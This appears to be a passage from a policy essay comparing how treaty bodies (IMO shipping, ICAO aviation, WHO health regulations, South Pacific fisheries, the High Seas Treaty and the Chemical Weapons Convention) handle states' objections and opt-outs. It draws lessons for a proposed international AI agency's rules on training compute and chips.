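
For decades, this procedure was a matter for specialists. It became the subject of a diplomatic dispute in October 2025, when the IMO tried to use it to adopt a carbon price for shipping.

The Net-Zero Framework would limit the greenhouse gas that ships over 5,000 gross tonnage may emit per unit of energy from their fuel, and the limits would tighten each year. A ship that missed its targets would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. The framework was drafted as a new chapter of the MARPOL air-pollution annex.

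In April 2025 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the text by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States stayed away from that meeting. It then campaigned against the framework over the summer, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO. Four days before the October meeting that was to adopt the framework, the US government said it was considering penalties against countries that supported it, including extra port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on officials.

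The United States threatened other governments because simply objecting would have gained it little. An objection would have freed only ships flying the American flag, which are a tiny part of the world fleet. Foreign-flagged ships carry most American seaborne trade, and they would still have had to comply and pass on the cost. The United States was complaining about the rule's effects on trade and fuel markets, so it had to block the rule or severely weaken it.

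On the Wednesday of the October meeting, the United States asked the committee to switch to explicit acceptance. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* gives the arguments. The American delegation said that such a divisive measure deserved the slower procedure, and that its supporters were using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Supporters replied that the IMO had used tacit acceptance for more than 50 years, that they had designed the framework around it, and that nobody had questioned it until that day. Most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep it, and Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance sometimes doesn't work.

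The American side had a point, because the framework was unlike the usual MARPOL amendment. BIMCO notes that it would have raised very large sums and required fuels that are not readily available. Several governments had doubted that a treaty on pollution standards could contain a fund, though the IMO's lawyers advised that it could. Governments that accept silence as consent for engine standards may not have meant to accept it for a carbon price.

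But under explicit acceptance, the framework could have failed without anyone voting against it. The text set fixed dates, the first of which fell soon after the 16 months would have ended. If ratifications had come in slowly, the dates for some requirements might have passed before those requirements became law.

The committee never voted on the question. On the Friday, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus abstained after supporting the framework in April, according to *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, a report by the engine industry association CIMAC. Japan and South Korea also dropped their earlier support and abstained, while China and India voted to postpone.

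Adjourning the meeting required a simple majority, whereas slightly more than a third of the parties voting could have defeated the framework. But more delegations could vote on adjournment than on adopting the framework, which was open only to parties to the air-pollution annex. There were 108 such parties at the time, according to the accession dates in the Dutch database. Since 127 delegations took part in the adjournment vote, at least 19 of them could not have voted on the framework.

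American threats probably had some effect on the shift, given their timing and the number of supporters that switched to abstaining, but it is hard to say how much. Some governments had their own doubts, and BIMCO thought the support in April had been unimpressive. More delegations also took part in October than in April, so changed votes explain only part of the result.

The adjournment also delayed rules that hardly anyone opposed, because the same package contained an emission control area for the North-East Atlantic and two smaller changes. An AI agency would do well to vote on routine updates separately from a new training-compute threshold.

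### Two deferrals later

The year's delay did not produce agreement. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reported that the United States called on the IMO in March 2026 to stop considering the framework. At its spring meeting, the committee kept the text under consideration and set up a working group to look for a compromise. The group finished in late November without an agreed text, although most of the states that spoke still backed the original design, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). A few days later, Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations now argued that any mandatory payment fell outside the annex.

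The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026, but instead of reconvening the adjourned session it approved a weaker outline as a basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the two sets of emission targets with a single set that would split in two at an unspecified date. The outline also lets shipping companies invest in decarbonization projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund as the original required.

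Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that if governments approve a version of this in April 2027, they could adopt it that October. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* reports that carbon pricing could not begin before 2029. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, has threatened to take the matter to international courts.

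Tacit acceptance starts only after adoption, and the framework has never been adopted, so the procedure has not been tested on it. Nobody knows whether opponents could have collected objections from a third of the parties in the ten months after adoption. The episode does show that a powerful state will fight a measure before the vote if opting out afterwards can't protect its interests.

When Costa Rica joined MARPOL's air-pollution annex in November 2025, a month after the adjournment, it declared that its silence would not count as consent to substantive amendments. These would take effect for it only after approval under its constitution. MARPOL already lets any party require its own express approval of a particular amendment, but Costa Rica tried to require this in advance for every substantive amendment. If many states did the same, such amendments would again depend on each of those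 states ratifying them.

### Aviation: comply or report the difference

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which some proposals for an AI agency take as a model, asks states for information more than for consent. Its Council, 36 states elected by the full membership, adopts technical standards on subjects ranging from runway markings to pilots' licences. Under article 90 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, adopting a standard takes the votes of two thirds of the Council, or 24 states.

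The Council then sends the standard to all 193 members. It takes effect within three months, or a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of members register their disapproval. That would take 97 states, and no standard appears ever to have drawn that much opposition.

Article 38 lets individual states opt out. A state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard, or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone that its reasons are good. If an existing standard is changed, the state has 60 days from the change's adoption to give notice or say what it intends to do. ICAO then informs the other members.

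A government that misses the 60-day deadline breaks its duty to report but keeps the right to differ. It can notify ICAO when it discovers the problem, even years later. Iceland, by contrast, could not object to the whaling moratorium once the deadline had passed.

ICAO sorts the differences that states file into three categories: national rules that are stricter than the standard, rules that reach the same result by other means, and rules that are less protective or missing. A count of differences would therefore be a poor measure of non-compliance. The United States publishes a long list of its differences, partly because it has a large body of aviation law and checks it against the standards. A country with only a few officials may file very few differences yet follow far fewer standards in practice.

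States clearly do not file all their differences from ICAO's standards. In auditing its members' safety oversight, ICAO has found that many lack a reliable system for comparing their national rules with the standards. An empty entry can therefore mean either full compliance or that nobody has checked. There is no good way to count unreported differences, and these are the dangerous ones because foreign pilots can prepare only for differences that have been published.

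ICAO's carbon scheme for international flights, CORSIA, can be compared with the Net-Zero Framework to see whether the freedom to differ helps ICAO adopt rules that would otherwise stall. The Council adopted the scheme's standards in June 2018. European Union states then filed differences because their own emissions trading rules did not match, and the scheme still went ahead. But its requirements for airlines are lighter than those the shipping framework would place on shipowners, and states could choose whether to take part in its offsetting until 2027. This milder content may explain its adoption better than the freedom to differ under article 38 does.

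Other countries also don't have to accept a difference that a state has filed. Under article 33, they have to recognize a foreign aircraft's or pilot's certificate only if the requirements behind it meet ICAO's minimum standards. The United States goes further and rates foreign aviation authorities. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023. Countries that control access to a large market can enforce these standards more effectively than ICAO can.

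### No differences over the high seas

A state can keep a different rule over its own territory but not over the high seas. Article 12 of the Chicago Convention provides that the rules in force there are those established under the convention. The ICAO Council has decided that these are the Rules of the Air, the annex on how aircraft fly and avoid each other, and that they apply without exception.

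Twenty-four states on the Council can therefore change the traffic rules over the oceans for every member, unless 97 members disapprove. This arrangement is close to the ozone adjustment procedure, and the United States and China have both accepted it for decades. States can tolerate it for two reasons. No government has territory over the oceans where it could apply its own rule, and two aircraft following different rules may collide, so every state gains more from a common rule than from its preferred one.

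The convention also applies only to civil aircraft, so governments gave up their opt-out for those aircraft alone. Military aircraft must fly with due regard for the safety of civil ones, but the Council can't write their rules.

An AI agency could expect similar acceptance for rules that work only if every state follows them, such as a common format for reporting incidents or a common method of counting training compute. Similar acceptance is less likely for a lower threshold, because a state that ignores it may gain an advantage over those that comply.

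### Health: the amendments of 2024

The International Health Regulations set out what governments must do when a disease may spread across borders, such as reporting an outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO). The World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member has a vote, can amend the regulations by a simple majority, though it normally works by consensus. Under article 22 of the WHO's constitution, regulations then take effect for every member that does not reject them or enter reservations within a fixed period.

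A state can reject an amendment without giving a reason, and none of the amendment then applies to it. A reservation excludes only part of the amendment, and other states can challenge the reservation. However many states reject an amendment, it still takes effect for the rest, so there is no equivalent of the one-third block in shipping.

States used to have 18 months to reject an amendment. In 2022 the Assembly, acting on a US proposal, cut this to ten months for future amendments. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the shorter deadline and kept the old one. For a time, parties to the same treaty followed different versions of its amendment procedure, as with the ozone voting rule.

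The Assembly adopted a larger set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", a committee to support implementation, and a mechanism to coordinate funding. The WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, so most had until 19 July 2025 to reject the changes, which took effect two months later.

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they would allow the WHO to order lockdowns and travel restrictions. Their claim was wrong, or at best a fear about where the rules might lead, since the regulations define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. The rejection was still valid, because the procedure does not require a state to have a good reason.

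The United States used the opt-out even though it had not been outvoted. The Biden administration helped negotiate the amendments and joined the consensus, and the Trump administration then opted out to undo that decision. When an objection period spans an election, the next government can reject rules that its predecessor accepted. A shorter period would prevent this but leave less time for states that need parliamentary approval.

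### Did the opt-out have any bearing on the US exit?

President Trump ordered the American withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, six months before the United States rejected the amendments. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after the United States gave notice. It therefore can't have been a response to losing a dispute over the amendments, and the right to reject them did not prevent it.

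In his order, he complained about the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the political influence of other members and the size of American dues. He had made similar complaints in July 2020, years before the 2024 amendments, when he first gave notice of withdrawal. President Biden cancelled that notice before it took effect. The 2025 order also states that the amendments would have no binding force on the United States, but an administration that objected only to the amendments could have rejected them and stayed in the WHO. An opt-out from rules can't satisfy a government that objects to the organization's budget, its leadership or the influence of a rival.

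The United States had reason to reject the amendments even though it was leaving the WHO. They would have taken effect in September 2025, while it was still a member. It was also unclear whether leaving would end American obligations under the regulations, since they have parties outside the organization, such as Liechtenstein and the Holy See. Kennedy and Rubio said that the amendments would become binding regardless of the withdrawal.

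The United States had stayed in the WHO for more than 70 years with the same right to reject its regulations, so this single, unusual case gives no reason to think that an opt-out drives states away and only weak evidence that it fails to keep them in.

### Who has to act, and what inaction costs

| System | If a state does nothing | How it can stay out | After the deadline | What others can do |
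|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS and MARPOL | The change binds it | Object or make a declaration | No general right to opt out | Apply the standard to its ships in their ports |
| ICAO, national airspace | Others assume it complies | Notify a difference | It can still notify one | Refuse certificates below the minimum standard |
| ICAO, high seas | The rule binds it | No individual opt-out | None | Insist on the common rule |
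| International Health Regulations | The amendment binds it | Reject it or enter a reservation | No right to reject | Apply the amendment among themselves |

Ratification requires a rule's supporters to get it through one parliament after another, whereas these procedures put the burden on its opponents. To block a shipping rule, opponents must persuade a third of the parties to object in writing, and to block an aviation rule, a majority. In health, they can only exempt themselves from the rule.

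The burden is heaviest for governments with few officials, which may miss a deadline without ever having decided to accept the rule. In aviation, a state that hasn't noticed a new standard may not comply with it, and everyone who relies on its silence then wrongly assumes that it does. In an AI agency, this could be worse than an open opt-out. If a government failed to apply a wider definition of AI chips and didn't report the failure, the agency would count the country's data centres as compliant while nobody inspected them.

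The United States and China would rarely miss a deadline by accident, and they can easily send a letter to opt out. For them, the value of an opt-out depends on what it protects. The health opt-out kept the amendments from applying to the United States at home, which was all the administration wanted from it. The shipping opt-out would have left American importers paying for a rule that applied to other countries' ships. An opt-out from an AI rule could resemble either one. A state that opted out of a training-compute threshold could go on training models on its own territory. But if the other members also refused to sell chips to anyone above the threshold, that state would have much the same reason to fight the vote as the United States had in London.

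## Objections that must be justified or reviewed

A state can opt out of a whaling, shipping or health rule without justifying itself, but some other treaties set conditions on objecting. An objector may have to show that the rule is unlawful or unfair, protect the same fish or habitat in another way, or renew its objection every few years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an objection to a technical change only moves the decision to a meeting of all the parties, which can then bind the objector.

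### The South Pacific fisheries convention

The design that has been used in the most cases is that of the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), which manages fishing on the high seas of the South Pacific. Its convention took effect in August 2012. Members try to decide by consensus, and if that fails, three quarters of those voting can adopt a measure such as a catch limit. The measure normally binds every member 90 days after the secretariat gives notice of it.

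Under article 17(2), a member may object within 60 days of the notice. The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013) reproduces the conditions for objecting. The member must explain its grounds in detail, adopt an alternative measure that is "equivalent in effect" and starts on the same date, and tell the secretariat what that measure is.

The convention accepts only two grounds:

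- the decision unjustifiably discriminates against the objector "in form or in fact", or
- the decision conflicts with the convention or with the law of the sea.

A government can't object just because a limit is expensive, or because it would have read the scientific advice differently.

A panel of three experts then reviews the objection. The objector chooses one, the commission's chairperson chooses another, and the two sides agree on the third, who presides. The panel must be in place within 30 days of the end of the objection period and must report within 45 days after that. If everyone uses the full time, the report comes 135 days after the original notice. Until then, the disputed part of the measure binds the other members but not the objector.

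The panel decides separately whether the objector's grounds are good and whether its alternative is equivalent. The panel can also recommend its own alternative. An objector that loses on both points must follow the original decision or take the matter to formal dispute settlement.

### Russia's missing quota, 2013

The commission's first meeting, in early 2013, led to the first objection. The members wanted to save the Chilean jack mackerel. Catches had peaked at about five million tonnes in 1995, and by 2010 the spawning stock had fallen to an estimated 3% of its unfished level. The commission capped the 2013 catch at 360,000 tonnes and divided most of it in proportion to what each member had caught in 2010. Chile got 249,796 tonnes and Russia got nothing.

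Russia had reported catching 41,315 tonnes in 2010, all of it with one ship, the *Lafayette*. But French inspectors who boarded the ship in Tahiti found no fishing gear, and the French authorities later concluded that it was a former oil tanker converted into a processing vessel. Peru's records showed that four Peruvian boats had transferred 31,275 tonnes of fish to it that year. Including Russia's full figure would therefore have counted some fish twice, and the commission left the whole figure out.

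Russia objected on 19 April and set its own limit of 19,944 tonnes. This was 5.54% of the total, the share it would have had if the others had accepted its 2010 figure. It said it would stop fishing once all fleets together had caught 360,000 tonnes, even if it had not reached its own limit.

The SPRFMO Review Panel agreed with Russia that the decision discriminated against it. Members had reason to doubt the *Lafayette*'s catch, and the panel could not tell where the other 10,000 tonnes or so had come from. But nobody had given a convincing reason why a country with a long history in the fishery should get no quota. The panel rejected Russia's other ground, finding no conflict with the convention or the law of the sea.

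The panel also rejected Russia's alternative. Even with the total capped, 19,944 tonnes for Russia would probably have come out of the shares of members that were relying on their quotas that season. It recommended instead that Russia let its ships fish only if official data showed that the other fleets would probably leave part of the 360,000 tonnes uncaught, and only until the total was reached.

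This gave Russia little to catch. The reported catch for 2013 was 353,123 tonnes, which left 6,877 tonnes, about a third of what Russia had claimed. Russia accepted the recommendation that August. The next year the commission gave it a quota of 13,445 tonnes, and by 2018 its quota was 18,907 tonnes. The finding of discrimination probably helped, although the total limit had also grown by then.

New Zealand had argued that when the disputed rule divides a fixed total, any extra fish for the objector must either raise the total or shrink somebody else's share. On that view, no alternative could be equivalent, and the right to object to a quota would be worthless. The panel avoided this result by offering Russia only fish that nobody else would catch. *Implementing Article 28 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement*, a journal article on the case, gives a positive overall assessment of the review but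 also describes a dilemma in the requirement of an equivalent measure.

### Ecuador's request for more, 2018

Ecuador had a weaker case. In February 2018 the commission divided that year's catch using percentages it had agreed the year before, which gave Ecuador 1,377 tonnes. Ecuador wanted 6,500 tonnes, which it said was the minimum needed to keep one vessel in business on the high seas. According to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018), Ecuador lost the vote 13 to 1. It objected on 28 March.

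It argued that the commission had divided the fish by past catches alone, which penalizes developing countries that have never had the money to build a fleet. The country had also missed the 2017 meeting that set the percentages, because of the aftermath of a large earthquake.

The panel rejected both permitted grounds. It held that the commission has wide discretion over quotas, so an objector needs compelling evidence that the commission exceeded it. The commission had clearly considered more than past catches, since it gave Ecuador a first quota in 2015, when Ecuador had no high seas catch. Members had also considered Ecuador's requests in 2017 and 2018, although both arrived late. But the panel said that if the commission kept refusing to raise Ecuador's quota for much longer without other good reasons, the refusal might become discriminatory.

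Ecuador's alternative measure failed too. The commission had set two limits for 2018:

| Limit | Tonnes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range of the stock | 576,000 | Members "should not exceed" it |
| High seas and Chile's waters | 517,582 | Binding |
| Difference | 58,418 | Left for the waters of Peru and Ecuador |

Ecuador called the difference a reserve and proposed to take its extra 5,123 tonnes from it. On paper, this would have kept the overall total at 576,000 tonnes. But the commission could not bind Peru in its own waters without Peru's consent. If Ecuador had caught more on the high seas while the coastal catch stayed the same, the overall catch would have risen. The panel concluded that the proposal put the stock's recovery at risk.

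Several governments asked the panel how Ecuador might get a larger share in future. The panel suggested, for example, that members with very small quotas could have first refusal when others transferred theirs, or that the commission could redistribute unused quota. Ecuador instead gained a larger share by agreeing in 2020 that the commission's limits would apply in its own waters. Its share rose from about 0.24% to 1.26% without reducing anyone else's, according to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023). That was a larger percentage than Ecuador had asked for in 2018, though it now had to cover coastal catches as well.

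Ecuador's use of its quota makes its case look weaker. It had transferred its whole 2018 quota to Chile almost four weeks before it objected. In 2022 it had 11,374 tonnes, transferred nearly all of it, and caught five tonnes. A quota has value even to a country that doesn't fish, so some objections may be more about money than access to the sea.

### Russia and China, 2023

By 2023 the stock had recovered enough for the commission to raise the catch limit across the stock's whole range to 1,080,000 tonnes. The members then argued over what percentage each should get. Chile was landing about three quarters of the catch, partly with quota it obtained from other members, and wanted a larger share of its own. Belize, the Cook Islands and Panama wanted their first quotas.

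Russia and two other members argued that the extra shares should come only from states willing to give some up. Most of the others thought this would let every government keep its own share and leave the cuts to others. They reduced shares proportionally and set the new percentages for ten years. No existing member got fewer tonnes than before, because the total had grown by 20%. The measure passed by 13 votes to 3, with China, Peru and Russia against.

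Of the three outvoted states, only Russia took its objection to a hearing. Peru did not object, just as it had not objected after losing a vote in 2022. China objected on 20 April, ten days after Russia, but withdrew its objection on 2 June. In 2022 China had transferred 45,000 tonnes of its 57,129-tonne quota and caught nothing itself, so its interest was mainly in the quota's value. Russia's hearing took place on 26 June, and the panel issued its findings on 1 July, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel established under the Convention on the Conservation and Management*.

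SPRFMO's *Article 17* lists three objections so far, one from Ecuador and two from Russia, all about how the jack mackerel quota was divided. In 2013 and 2018, neither objector tried to escape the overall catch limit as such. The conditions on objections may have discouraged this, since a state that simply wants to catch more can hardly offer an equivalent measure. Members that had watched the stock collapse may also have had little to gain from exceeding the limit, since their quotas have value only if the stock survives.

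### Renewable objections on the high seas

The agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, usually called the High Seas Treaty, took effect on 17 January 2026. It lets its parties create protected areas in waters that belong to no state. Article 23 sets out how they decide on those areas and how an outvoted state can object.

The parties first try for consensus. If they can't reach it, two thirds of those voting must agree that they have exhausted all efforts at consensus, and three quarters must then support the measure. With 80 parties voting, it would take 54 votes to end the search for consensus and 60 to pass the measure.

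A decision takes effect 120 days after the meeting and binds every party that has not objected by then. A party that objects must give its reasons in writing. Two of the three permitted grounds, unjustifiable discrimination and conflict with the agreement or the objector's rights under the law of the sea, closely resemble SPRFMO's. The third is that the objector can't practicably comply at the time, despite all reasonable efforts. A government that just needs longer to pass a law, as the Czech Republic seems to in the whaling commission, could use that ground openly.

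The duty to offer a substitute is weaker than SPRFMO's because an objector must adopt an equivalent measure only "to the extent practicable". It must also avoid undermining the decision, unless it has to act to exercise its rights or perform its duties under the law of the sea. It reports on both to the next regular conference and periodically afterwards.

The new feature is that objections expire unless they are renewed every three years. Suppose a protected area takes effect on 1 June 2028 over one party's objection. By 1 June 2031, that party must send a renewal and explain its original grounds again. The secretariat must warn it 60 days before the deadline. If the party does nothing, its objection lapses and the decision binds it 120 days later, at the end of September. A party can therefore become bound by staying silent either when the decision is new or at any later renewal date.

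This would have made little difference to Norway, which would presumably have renewed its whaling objection each time. It would matter more to governments that object and then lose interest, or whose successors would rather not defend the objection in public. Article 23 does not limit the number of renewals.

No panel reviews an objection automatically. Another party that thinks the grounds are false would have to start dispute proceedings under the law of the sea, which takes time and diplomatic goodwill. In practice, the objector's own assessment of its grounds is likely to stand unless another government brings a case.

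No state has objected under article 23. Only the conference of the parties can create a protected area under the agreement, and it does not have to hold its first meeting until January 2027. Each proposal must go through consultations and a scientific review first, so the earliest objections are probably years away.

### Technical changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a disputed technical change goes back to the members for a decision. This procedure has the same basic design as the nuclear test-ban treaty's, but states have used this one, on a subject that mattered to a major power.

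The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its Annex on Chemicals lists particular substances that governments must also declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses. Under article XV(4), all changes to this annex go through the quick procedure in article XV(5), and so do changes to most other annex provisions if they are purely administrative or technical. The procedure works like this:

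1. A state proposes a change, and the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 60 days to assess its consequences.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If even one party objects, the Conference of all the parties decides at its next session. It tries for consensus but can decide by two thirds of those voting.
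5. An approved change normally takes effect for every party 180 days after the director-general's notice, including any that objected.

A party can also object when the Council recommends *rejecting* a proposal. This too sends the question to the Conference, so the Council can't block a proposal on its own if a party wants a decision. The Conference also decides whether a change to the other annexes is technical, which prevents supporters from presenting a new obligation as an update.

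Without objections, the three periods add up to 360 days. That is slower than the whaling procedure, but no state can remain outside the result.

### The Novichok listing

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed late in the Cold War. In March 2018 somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, but none was listed in the convention's schedules.

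On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Each entry would describe a chemical structure that can vary in several places, so the two entries would cover a very large number of compounds. The Council recommended the proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, 90 days later. Russia, a Council member, did not force a vote.

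Russia, however, had made a rival proposal in November with five groups of chemicals. It went beyond the joint proposal and included carbamates, another class of nerve agent. In February the Council declined to recommend the rival proposal. Russia then objected to the joint proposal within the 90 days, and the matter went to the Conference.

The two sides worked out a compromise over the following months. Russia dropped the group of chemicals that other governments had disputed, and in October the Council recommended the rest. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Schedule 1 gained four entries, two from the joint proposal and two from Russia's, and they took effect for every party on 7 June 2020.

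Russia held up the joint Western proposal, got most of its own in return, and joined the consensus on both, so no state was outvoted. Without Russia's objection, the Western proposal would have taken effect in about October 2019, roughly eight months earlier than it did.

Russia had reason to settle, because the Conference could have overruled it. At a special session in June 2018, members had voted by 82 to 24, well over two thirds, to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks, despite strong Russian opposition. Western governments had little reason to insist on a vote, because Russia's remaining additions were also dangerous chemicals that they were content to control. The case is therefore better evidence of how the procedure encourages a bargain than of whether a major power would obey a technical change it had voted against.

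The list also went out of date almost at once. After the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list. Manufacturers could evade a definition of AI chips in a similar way, by redesigning a chip to fall just outside it. Each correction under a procedure like the OPCW's would take about a year even if nobody objected.

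### Speed, judges and determined objectors

| | SPRFMO | High Seas Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to object | 60 days from notice | 120 days from the meeting | 90 days from the Council's recommendation |
| Effect on other states | None, the measure binds them after 90 days | None, the decision binds them after 120 days | The change waits for the Conference |
| Who judges the objection | Three experts | Nobody, unless another party starts a dispute | The Conference, by two thirds if necessary |
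| If the objector persists | It must go to formal dispute settlement or comply | It can renew every three years | The change binds it unless it leaves |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the list of chemicals can bind every member, but only after a delay. The Conference normally meets once a year, so an objection made just after one session can hold up a change for most of the following year, and the 180-day waiting period starts only after that. This delay is tolerable for a list of chemicals because using them as weapons is banned in the meantime. But if an AI agency proposed a lower training-compute threshold, a state that expected to be outvoted could object and use the delay to finish training runs that the new threshold would forbid. The agency could address this by applying a disputed threshold provisionally until its conference decides. One published draft AI treaty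 also has a 90-day rule, so this problem could arise in practice.

Expert panels are faster and can be fairer to a minority. The 2013 panel found that a large majority had treated Russia unjustly, and a conference of the same governments probably wouldn't have said so. But a panel depends on facts it can check. In the *Lafayette* case, the panel had inspection reports and Peru's shipping data and still couldn't say where all the fish came from. A panel on AI would need records of secret training runs, and the United States or China might refuse to show them to outside experts.

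A panel would also find it harder to judge what counts as an equivalent measure for AI rules. Fishing quotas are all in tonnes, so a panel can see whether an alternative would raise the total catch. If a state rejected a lower training-compute threshold and offered stricter testing of large models instead, the panel would have no common unit for comparing the two. Experts could disagree in good faith, and the requirement would then restrain an objector much less than in a fishery.

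None of the three procedures can force a determined government to change what it does. A SPRFMO member could ignore the panel and keep fishing, though it would be breaking the convention openly and could face a legal case. An objector to a marine protected area only has to keep renewing its objection and giving a permitted reason. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can leave on 90 days' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. An approved change usually takes effect after 180 days, so a government that lost the vote in the Conference would have time to leave before the change bound it.

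## When an outvoted state complies, objects or leaves

No procedure can force a determined government to obey, so an outvoted state can choose to obey the new rule, leave the treaty or, if the treaty allows it, object and stay. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates when a right to object changes what the state does.

### Three costs

The state compares three costs:

- **C** is the cost of obeying the new rule.
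- **P** is the cost of objecting while staying, such as lost goodwill, sanctions or the work of defending the objection.
- **G** is what membership is worth compared with being outside, and therefore what the state loses by leaving.

Without a right to object, an outvoted state complies if C is at most G, and otherwise leaves. With the right, it complies if C is the lowest of C, P and G, objects if P is lowest, and leaves if G is lowest. Suppose G is 10.

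| C | P | Without a right to object | With a right to object | What the right changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | Obeys | Objects | The other members lose its compliance |
| 14 | 2 | Leaves | Objects | The other members keep it in the treaty |
| 6 | 8 | Obeys | Obeys | Nothing |

Japan and the Soviet Union may have been in the first position when they objected to the minke whale quota for 1973–74, because they stayed in the whaling commission and, under American pressure, agreed to obey the next quota. Iceland fits the second, because it left the commission when it had no opt-out and rejoined with one. Japan's position in the 1980s resembled the third, because American pressure led it to withdraw its objection to the moratorium.

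The right to object therefore matters only if P is lower than both C and G. It then helps or hurts the other members depending on whether C is above G, which they can't observe. A government whose C is 6 has a strong incentive to claim that it is 14.

Drafters can raise P, though, by making objectors give reasons, adopt an equivalent measure or renew the objection every few years. Suppose this raises P from 2 to 9. A state with a C of 6 now complies, and one with a C of 14 still objects and stays. With P just below G, the other members get the compliance in the first row and avoid the exit in the second. If drafters set P above G, at 11, the state with a C of 14 leaves, as it would if it had no right to object.

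G differs between states. Membership of an AI agency might be worth 30 to a country that depends on imported chips and only 3 to one that designs its own. With P at 9, the country that designs its own chips would leave if it lost more than 3 by complying with a rule. Conditions on objecting that work well for most members could therefore be too demanding for the strongest ones.

### Cheating in secret

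The model leaves out a fourth option, which is to stay and cheat while claiming to obey. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer, a law professor, asks why a government would announce its exit if it could break the treaty secretly with little risk of detection. Part of his answer is that exit is lawful. A state that follows the withdrawal procedure doesn't have to defend itself before the treaty's tribunal or face the treaty's sanctions. The remaining members can try to deny it the benefits of membership, but they can't accuse it of breaking the treaty. A state that objects to a rule has similar protection when it doesn't follow that rule.

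A state that cheats can expect to lose roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If inspectors would catch it 30% of the time and the penalty is 10, its expected loss is 3. A state with a C of 6 would then cheat under a binding rule, although the table shows it obeying. If it would lose only 2 by objecting, it would object openly instead. In this case, the binding rule would not make the state comply, and the other members would wrongly believe that it was complying.

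An opt-out doesn't guarantee honesty either. The Soviet Union hid large whale catches for decades while it had the right to object. It presumably expected nobody to find out, which made cheating more attractive than objecting openly. If an AI agency's inspectors could rarely detect a large training run, the choice between a binding rule and an opt-out would matter less than it seems.

### Bargaining before the vote

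The model also holds C fixed, but the majority writes the rule and can lower C by weakening it. If the majority knows that a state will leave over any rule costing more than 10, it can weaken a rule that would have cost 14. If the state can object at a cost of 2, the majority must weaken the rule much further or accept the objection. A right to object can therefore weaken rules even when no state uses it, and a count of objections would not show this effect.

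Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, a conference paper, build a formal model of a similar bargain. A dominant group of members can change an organization's policies at the expense of a weaker group. A group is weak in this sense if it can't block decisions, so even a powerful country can be in it. Suppose the organization is worth 10 to the weaker group, and breaking away without a legal right to leave would cost that group another 3. The result depends on the weaker group's rights:

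- With neither a veto nor a right to leave, it will put up with new policies that cost it up to 13.
- With a free right to leave, it will put up with a cost of up to 10.
- With a veto, it can block any new policy that harms it.

The dominant group knows that the weaker group will leave if pushed too far, so it stops just short of that point and nobody leaves. The right to leave still protects the weaker group, because it reduces what the others can impose. This result holds only if everyone knows everyone else's costs. Real majorities sometimes misjudge how much a state will tolerate, and they may also prefer to keep the strict rule and lose that state.

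The paper also considers a state that gains an advantage by leaving while the others remain bound. If leaving would bring it an extra 4, the majority can impose only 6 before it leaves. This case is probably the closest to AI, because a state that left could train larger models while its rivals kept to the threshold, which would strengthen its threat to leave. But the advantage might not last long, since Daßler and colleagues expect the others to leave too if they can.

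They then checked which of 264 international organizations founded between the mid-1940s and 2014 had a withdrawal clause at the start.

| Voting rule | Organizations | With a withdrawal clause |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 41% |
| Majority, equal votes | 122 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 77% |

After adjusting for differences such as subject matter and the inequality of members' power, Daßler and colleagues estimate that the probability of having a withdrawal clause is about 70% for organizations that can outvote a member and 40% for those that can't. States that give up their veto seem to want a way out. But the founders chose the voting rule and the withdrawal clause together, and Daßler and colleagues don't claim that one caused the other. Their fullest analysis also covers only 171 of the organizations.

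### When the objector dominates the activity

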